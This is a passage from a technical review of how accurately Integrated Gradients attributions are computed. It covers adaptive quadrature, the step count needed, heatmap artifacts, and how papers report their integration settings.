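4. Repeat the third step until the sum of the estimated errors is small enough.

According to *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature* (2010), routines of this kind date from 1973. The Kronrod extension of an $n$-point Gauss rule has $2n+1$ points and is exact for polynomials up to degree $3n+1$.

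For IG, each gradient provides the integrands of all the features at once, so the routine has to combine many differences into one error estimate. Adding up their absolute values is sensible because errors in different features then can't cancel as they do in the completeness gap. Software could also check completeness on each subinterval. The attributions from the subinterval between $a$ and $b$ should add up to the change in output between those two points, and by the argument Feng and colleagues use for the whole path, any gap is the error in integrating the directional derivative there.

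The two checks detect different problems. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 within about 1% of the path, around $\alpha = 0.4$, and the first five points are at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gradient is practically zero at all five, so two estimates of the integral based on these points are both close to zero, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The local completeness gap does, because the outputs at 0.25 and 0.5 differ by 1. If instead two features have large gradients of opposite sign on some stretch, the local completeness gap can be zero while the difference between the two estimates shows that more points are needed.

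When the integrand jumps, adaptive methods also avoid the lower limit on the error of fixed rules. Suppose a gradient drops by $J$ at one unknown position and is constant elsewhere. Computing the gradient at both ends and then halving the interval ten times takes 12 gradients and locates the jump to within 1/1024 of the path, so the error is at most $J/2048$. With any fixed choice of 12 points, the worst-case error is at least about $J/26$. In a deep network with thousands of small jumps, this advantage may largely disappear, because nearly every subinterval contains some of them and the refined steps end up almost evenly spaced.

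Methods can vary the number of points in each subinterval as well as its length. In tests, the algorithm from *An Adaptive Variable Order Quadrature Strategy* (2015) used long subintervals with many points where the integrand was smooth, and very short ones with few points near singularities. A similar method might suit transformers with a zero baseline, where normalization can make the integrand spike near the start of the path, though it is smoother elsewhere.

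### The conflict with batching

A graphics processor is most efficient when it computes many gradients at once, which is possible when the schedule is known in advance. Bhat and Raychowdhury cite this as an advantage over Guided IG. The procedure above has no such schedule, because it uses the results from each subinterval to choose the next. Its rules also require many gradients compared with the step counts common in IG. A 21-point Gauss–Kronrod rule takes 63 gradients for the whole path and its two halves, already more than Captum's default of 50.

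Adaptive routines can be much slower than fixed rules. *Towards quantitative precision in functional QCD I* (2024), a study in particle physics, found Gauss-Legendre rules with a fixed number of points at least ten times faster than adaptive routines, mainly because fixed rules are easy to run in parallel and need no error checks. The results did not differ significantly. However, the study's integrands were very regular, which favours fixed rules. If the integrand has a narrow bump along the path, a fixed rule might need many more points.

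A compromise is to split every subinterval that fails the error test in each round and compute the new gradients in one batch. Going from 16 intervals to a finest spacing of 1/1024 then takes six rounds. Hegazy, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Path Optimization for Finding Transition States*, use an integrator of this type, PadaQuad, which halves the steps that fail a Gauss–Kronrod error test and evaluates the new points in parallel. They use it to find the path a reaction takes between two molecular structures by minimizing an integral along the path.

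PadaQuad can choose its points to make either the integral or its derivatives with respect to all the parameters that describe the path accurate. Hegazy and colleagues chose the derivatives because they use them to improve the path. By the same reasoning, an adaptive version of IG should test the error of the separate attributions, since testing only the directional derivative would place the points according to the completeness gap. No one has published a test of PadaQuad on feature attributions, so its speed on an image classifier or language model is unknown.

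### More steps for difficult cases

A simpler method keeps the points evenly spaced and varies their number between inputs or baselines. It first runs every case with a moderate number of steps, then uses more steps to rerun only the cases that fail a check. Both runs can use full batches. This method works best when a few cases account for most of the error.

Achara and colleagues did this for one constructed medical question, raising the number of points from 512 to 2,048 for five of its 128 baselines. The gap then averaged 0.004 over the baselines and was at most 0.025, within their respective limits of 0.01 and 0.05. They calculated the gap for each baseline before averaging the attributions, so that errors from different baselines could not cancel. They also compared attributions computed with different numbers of points and required the Euclidean distance between them to be at most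 10% of their size. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single question.

The completeness gap alone is not enough to select the difficult cases, because errors can cancel out. Testing likely difficult cases can also help when choosing the initial number of steps. For their weather and ocean models, Lucatelli and colleagues examined 50 random targets and, separately, the 50 with the largest prediction errors. Completeness still varied considerably at 4 steps, and they recommend 8 on a local machine with a graphics processor.

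Theoretical error bounds can help set the initial number of steps too. *IGU-LoRA* (Cui et al., 2026) applies IG to a model's parameters to distribute a limited number of trainable parameters during fine-tuning. It proves an upper bound on the error of the trapezoidal rule and uses it to guide the number of points. The bound assumes that the second derivatives of the loss change at a limited rate along the path. Because such bounds cover the worst case, relying on one alone may lead to many more steps than most inputs need.

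Some cases may fail even with many steps. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) integrate gradients along the updates that a language model receives during training, to find which parts of an update make the model forget an earlier task. Their paper, *A Step Towards Forgetting*, uses an adaptive version of Simpson's rule that checks both the change in loss between endpoints and the agreement between coarser and finer sums. They raised the maximum from 129 points to 1,025 only for difficult paths. Of the 252 paths from two families of models, 204 passed every check, as did all 24 paths from a third.

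The remaining 48 paths are 19% of the 252, too many to leave out without comment. If gradients tend to change sharply along the difficult paths, an analysis without them would describe only the smoother part of the model's behaviour. Ruscio and colleagues list the unresolved cases in an appendix. A study that uses IG could do the same for inputs whose attributions still fail at the largest practical number of steps.

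## What too few steps do to heatmaps

An IG heatmap of a photograph often shows bright specks around the object, in parts of the background that seem irrelevant to the prediction. Too few steps can cause these specks, but so can the network's gradients. If the gradients are the cause, the exact attributions would also look speckled, and more steps would not help. The cause is rarely clear from the heatmap alone, partly because the plotting software hides some numerical errors and makes others easier to see.

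### How attributions become a picture

For a colour image, IG gives three attributions per pixel, one per colour channel, and many are negative. A common way to turn them into a heatmap is to add up the three channels, take the absolute value, clip the largest values and rescale the result to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), for example, takes absolute values, clips everything above the 99th percentile and then rescales.

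Adding up the channels cancels errors of opposite sign, but it can also make small errors large relative to the total. Suppose a pixel's exact attributions are 0.50 for red, −0.30 for green and −0.18 for blue, and a coarse sum makes each of them 0.01 too large. No channel is off by more than 6%, but the pixel's total is 0.05 instead of 0.02. If the software takes absolute values before adding, the total is 0.97 instead of 0.98. This reduces the error to about 1%, but it also makes a nearly black pixel bright.

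Taking absolute values hides attributions with the wrong sign and stops errors from averaging out. If the errors in an empty patch of background are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, the patch gets an average brightness of about $0.8s$. Blurring the signed map would cancel most of these errors, but blurring after taking absolute values leaves the average brightness unchanged.

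Clipping a heatmap at the 99th percentile gives full brightness to every pixel above that value, about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and hides any errors in their relative size. It also makes faint errors more visible. If the largest attribution is five times the 99th percentile, clipping makes every pixel below the cutoff five times as bright as it would be without clipping.

Rescaling removes any percentage error that all pixels share. Without clipping, though, if a coarse sum gives one pixel five times the true maximum, rescaling dims every other pixel to a fifth of its proper brightness. Software usually rescales each map separately, so equal brightness in two heatmaps doesn't mean equal attributions. Comparing two step counts by eye therefore requires drawing both maps on the same scale.

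### Poor sums as the cause

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* argues that inaccurate sums cause much of the noise in heatmaps. When its schedule chooses the sample points, the specks around a spoonbill (a wading bird) become fainter, and the attributions in another photograph concentrate slightly more on a mousetrap. The path, network and baseline are the same in both versions, so the change must come from integration error. Sotoudeh and Thakur found errors of 25–45% in maps that had passed the completeness check, which also suggests that such errors can be large enough to see.

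This evidence shows that some of the speckle comes from numerical error, but not how much would remain in an accurate map. The paper compares its maps with maps computed from evenly spaced steps, not with maps computed from thousands of steps.

### Large gradients where the output is flat

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, mention the Riemann sum as one possible cause of noise but present evidence for another. In one of their examples, the output hardly changes after $\alpha = 0.3$, so the directional derivative is close to zero on the rest of the path. The gradient still stays large there, which is possible because the directional derivative sums positive and negative contributions from many pixels, and these can cancel at every point.

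Kapishnikov and colleagues found that each pixel's own contributions often don't cancel along the path, because gradients at different positions tend to point in similar directions. A background pixel can therefore receive a sizeable attribution on a stretch where the output doesn't change. More steps would only compute that attribution more accurately.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested IG on closed paths, which lead from an image through two random points and back. The attributions on such a path must sum to zero, and they argue that each pixel's attribution should ideally be zero as well. Over 10,000 paths, IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG, depending on the network. This is weak evidence that Guided IG is more accurate, because any method that shrinks its attributions does well on the test, and one that always returned zero would get a perfect score.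 Guided IG had relative gaps above 60% in the RiemannOpt experiments. If its attributions were 60% too small, that alone would reduce the squared error by a factor of about 6.

To measure how much the flat stretch contributes, Miglani and colleagues split each path where the class logit had completed 90% of its total rise and computed the attributions from the two parts separately. They used a right Riemann sum with 200 steps on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

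| Network | Share of path after the split | Absolute attributions, after ÷ before | Similarity to full map, before | Similarity to full map, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72% | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 51% | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Similarity here means cosine similarity, where 1 means that two maps are proportional. The flat part accounts for only 10% of the change in output, but it has larger absolute attributions than the rising part and affects the look of the full map more. It is also much noisier than the rising part in the examples that Miglani and colleagues show. Their proposed remedy, Split IG, leaves out the flat part.

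These numbers also suggest that the noise is mostly not sampling error. On Inception-v3, the flat part is about 2.6 times as long as the rising part and has about 2.5 times the absolute attributions, so attributions build up at nearly the same rate on both. The individual gradients are smaller on the flat part, so they must cancel less along the way to build up as quickly. This fits Kapishnikov and colleagues' finding that the gradients point in similar directions.

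### What IDGI removes

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, locate the noise inside each step of the sum. Let $x_j$ and $x_{j+1}$ be neighbouring points on the path and $g$ the gradient at $x_j$. An ordinary left sum multiplies each component of $g$ by the feature's change over the step. Yang and colleagues split the step into a part that points along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. To a first approximation, moving at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the output, so they call this the noise direction and discard it. What remains is

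$$\mathrm{IDGI}_i = \sum_j \frac{g_i^2}{g\cdot g}\,\bigl(F(x_{j+1}) - F(x_j)\bigr)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient's component for feature $i$ and $g \cdot g$ is the sum of all the squared components. The fractions $g_i^2/(g\cdot g)$ add up to 1, so the attributions from one step sum to the change in output over that step. Adding up the steps cancels all the intermediate outputs and leaves $F(x) - F(x')$. The total is therefore correct for any number of steps, as long as the gradient isn't zero at a point where the formula needs it.

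The individual attributions still depend on the number of steps. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_2$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the formula gives the following.

| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 1.375 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 1.033 | 2 |
| limit | 1.044 | 0.956 | 2 |

With ten steps the two features are still in the wrong order, although the sum has been right from the start.

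The discarded part is not integration error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge numerical inaccuracy as a separate problem and set it aside. A linear model shows the difference, because IG has no integration error there. For $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ with the same baseline and input, IG attributes 3 and 1 to the two features, and IDGI attributes 3.6 and 0.4. The discarded part is −0.6 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second. It sums to zero, as Yang and colleagues say, but few people would call it noise, since the two terms contribute exactly 3 and 1.

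IDGI also divides the change in output without accounting for how far each feature moved. If $x_1$ stays at 0 while $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1, and IDGI assigns 0.9 of this to $x_1$, the feature that didn't change. IDGI can therefore highlight black pixels when the baseline is black, which IG cannot do. Some users may welcome that, but it makes IDGI a different explanation method rather than a more accurate way to compute IG.

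In IDGI, each step's attributions are proportional to the change in output, so flat stretches of the path contribute almost nothing. IDGI therefore suppresses much of the same noise as Split IG, which is probably why its heatmaps are cleaner.

### How much speckle belongs to the exact integral

Goh and colleagues suggest that the scattered specks may reflect the network's true gradients, which fluctuate more sharply as networks get deeper, until they resemble white noise. Whether the specks would then be integration error depends on how quickly a pixel's gradient changes along the path. If it changes quickly, the exact integral averages most of the fluctuation away, but a sum of 50 gradients, the number Goh and colleagues used, retains much of it. If it changes slowly, the exact integral retains the fluctuation too.

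Quadrupling the number of steps would roughly halve speckle that comes from fast, irregular fluctuations, but would hardly affect speckle that is also present in the exact integral. None of the papers on the causes of noise reports this test.

The evidence suggests that at high step counts, the noise in heatmaps comes from the exact integral. Kapishnikov and colleagues, Miglani and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all used 200 steps and still found noisy maps. Hesse and colleagues trained networks without biases, in which IG with a zero baseline equals input times gradient. Maps based on a single gradient tend to be speckled, which is another reason to expect speckle in exact IG maps.

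An exact computation would probably reproduce most of the speckle in a 200-step heatmap for an ordinary image classifier. At 20 or 50 steps, integration error could cause a large share of the speckle, but nobody has measured how much.

### Why the gap barely registers errors on flat stretches

Errors on a flat stretch are particularly hard to detect with the completeness gap. The pixels' contributions nearly cancel at every point there, so the weight the rule gives a point hardly affects the sum of all attributions, but it can change each pixel's attribution a lot.

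On average for Inception-v3, the flat part accounts for 10% of the change in output, but its absolute attributions sum to 2.54 times those of the rising part. If a rule integrates the rising part perfectly but makes every attribution from the flat part 40% too large, the relative gap is only 4%, and the map passes the 5% check. The total absolute error is still at least $0.4 \times 2.54/3.54$, or about 29%, of the absolute attributions in the exact map.

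Real errors would vary from pixel to pixel. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes gradient spikes as noisier on the flat parts of the path. With evenly spaced points, a spike is easy to miss or overweight. Comparing the attributions pixel by pixel at two step counts would usually reveal such errors.

### More steps and insertion scores

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the IDGI experiments on ten image classifiers and varied the number of steps from 8 to 128. For InceptionV3, they conclude that adding steps beyond about 32 brings little improvement. The table gives insertion scores for that network and for ResNet101V2.

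| Network and method | 8 steps | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, IG | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| InceptionV3, IDGI | 0.195 | 0.302 | 0.382 | 0.409 | 0.419 |
| ResNet101V2, IG | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.184 |
| ResNet101V2, IDGI | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.223 | 0.262 |

The conclusion holds for InceptionV3 but not for ResNet101V2, where both scores rise more after 32 steps than before. Plain IG gains 0.002 between 8 and 32 steps, then 0.018 between 32 and 128. The pattern is the same for ResNet152V2. Stopping at 32 steps because the score had levelled off would miss most of the improvement on both ResNets.

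IDGI depends more on the number of steps than IG does. On InceptionV3, IDGI's score more than doubles between 8 and 128 steps, while IG's rises by about a fifth. Singhi and Kumari had predicted this because IDGI's derivation uses a first-order approximation that is only accurate for small steps.

The integral may not have converged even where the insertion score has levelled off. In the RiemannOpt experiments, also on InceptionV3, IG's average relative gap fell from 71% at 16 steps to 7% at 128. Over the same range, Singhi and Kumari's insertion score rose by only 0.01, presumably because the order of the pixels hardly changed.

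A method can score better on insertion and related tests by computing something other than the integral, so these scores do not measure closeness to the exact integral. With only 8 steps, IDGI has a higher insertion score on InceptionV3 than IG has with 128. Split IG, which leaves out most of the path, also beats full IG on a test that compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones. On InceptionV3, Split IG scores 0.284 and full IG scores 0.249.

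The score also depends heavily on the implementation. Yang and colleagues report 0.348 for IG on InceptionV3 with 200 steps, while Singhi and Kumari report 0.135 with 128 steps. The two studies used different software and different trained copies of the network. The difference between their scores is about nine times as large as the effect of going from 8 to 128 steps.

Insertion scores also don't measure how noisy a heatmap looks. The new method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* beat the next best by only 0.44% on average in ranking-based tests, but by about 24% in tests of whether the attributions fall on the object.

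### Heatmaps recomputed with more steps

The closest thing to a study of how step counts change heatmaps is about text. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, explained the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models, on three text classification data sets. They computed the relative completeness gap at many step counts for 100 texts from each data set. A Riemann sum, apparently a right sum, consistently did better than Gauss-Legendre quadrature.

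For the larger BERT model on news articles, about 60 of the 100 texts had a completeness gap within 5% at some step count up to 100, and 98 did by 1,000. These counts include any text that passed once, even if it failed with more steps. With more than 1,000 steps, several texts had gaps above 100%, and with 5,000 steps some were still above 700%. Some texts had probably passed by luck. Some of the very large percentages could also come from texts whose output barely changes.

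Makino and colleagues trace the erratic gaps to large gradients on very short stretches of the path. For one text, the gap was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, because the 270-step sum missed a spike that the 870-step sum sampled. Missed spikes could also explain the poor results of Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces its points farther apart in the middle of the path.

They then drew the heatmaps of texts with persistent errors twice, once with a fixed number of steps and once with the number at which the gap first fell below 5%. The differences were concentrated on a few words, some of which had visible attributions only in the fixed-step version. A reader of that version could therefore have attributed the prediction to the wrong words.

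These examples show that too few steps can change a ranking, but not how often. Makino and colleagues chose them from the difficult cases and don't count how many of the 100 rankings changed. Even the better heatmap may be inaccurate, because a text can pass the 5% check by luck or when errors in different words cancel. Makino and colleagues recommend increasing the number of steps separately for each text until the error is small enough. It would be safer to compare the attributions as well.

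Makino and colleagues describe their study as the first quantitative analysis of how IG values vary with the number of steps, although Sotoudeh and Thakur had measured this for image classifiers in 2019. Other researchers have varied the number of steps in their own experiments, as De Santis and colleagues did for concept scores. No systematic study appears to have taken heatmaps or feature rankings from many papers and recomputed them with more steps, in medicine, genomics or any other field, so the number of published conclusions that would change is unknown.

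### What papers report

Biomedical papers show why such a study would be difficult. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies in neuropsychiatric subtypes* uses IG with 50 steps on brain scans of people with Parkinson's disease. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*, on detecting dementia, *Learning chemical sensitivity reveals mechanisms of cellular response*, on how cells respond to chemical compounds, and *Interpretable deep learning reveals the role of an E-box motif*, on mutations in antibody genes, also use 50 steps. *PlayMolecule Glimpse*, a tool for models of how small molecules bind to proteins, uses 100, and *Assessing comparative importance of DNA sequence and epigenetic modifications on gene expression* uses 200.

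All six papers give the number of steps, but none gives a completeness gap where it describes its use of IG. The dementia paper explains that the number of steps determines how good the approximation is, and *PlayMolecule Glimpse* says that 100 steps balance computation and quality well, but neither description includes a measured error. Six papers are not a representative sample. Nothing here shows that their maps are wrong, but readers can't tell from these descriptions how accurate the maps are.

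The integration rule is also often unclear. Four of the six used Captum, whose default is Gauss-Legendre quadrature with 50 points. The Parkinson's paper, one of these four, describes its calculation as a Riemann sum. The researchers may have changed the setting or used "Riemann sum" loosely for any weighted sum. Anyone reproducing the maps would have to ask them or try both rules.

The Parkinson's paper also processes the attributions in a way that makes errors accumulate. It makes five copies of each scan with random noise added, computes the attributions for each copy and averages their squares. If a computed attribution is $a + e$, where $a$ is the exact value and $e$ is an error that averages to zero over the five copies, the average of the squares is $a^2$ plus the average of $e^2$, so the errors add brightness to the heatmap instead of cancelling. The squares also no longer sum to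 the change in output, although the paper cites completeness as an advantage of IG.

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist from July 2026 would make such papers much easier to assess. The ten-item list includes the output that the attributions explain, the baseline, the path, the number of steps and the approximation error. It also covers whether the authors took absolute values or normalized, clipped, smoothed or recoloured the attributions before drawing them.

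The checklist doesn't list the integration rule or the completeness gap by name. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarpong and Commey include the completeness check among evaluation methods but call it trivial for methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom. It is trivial for exact attributions, but the sum of computed ones can be far from the required total, as the 71% gap at 16 steps shows.

Two more sentences in a methods section would be enough, such as "We used Gauss-Legendre quadrature with 50 points, and the relative completeness gap had a median of 2% and a 95th percentile of 6%. Doubling the number of points changed the attributions by 3% of their total absolute value."
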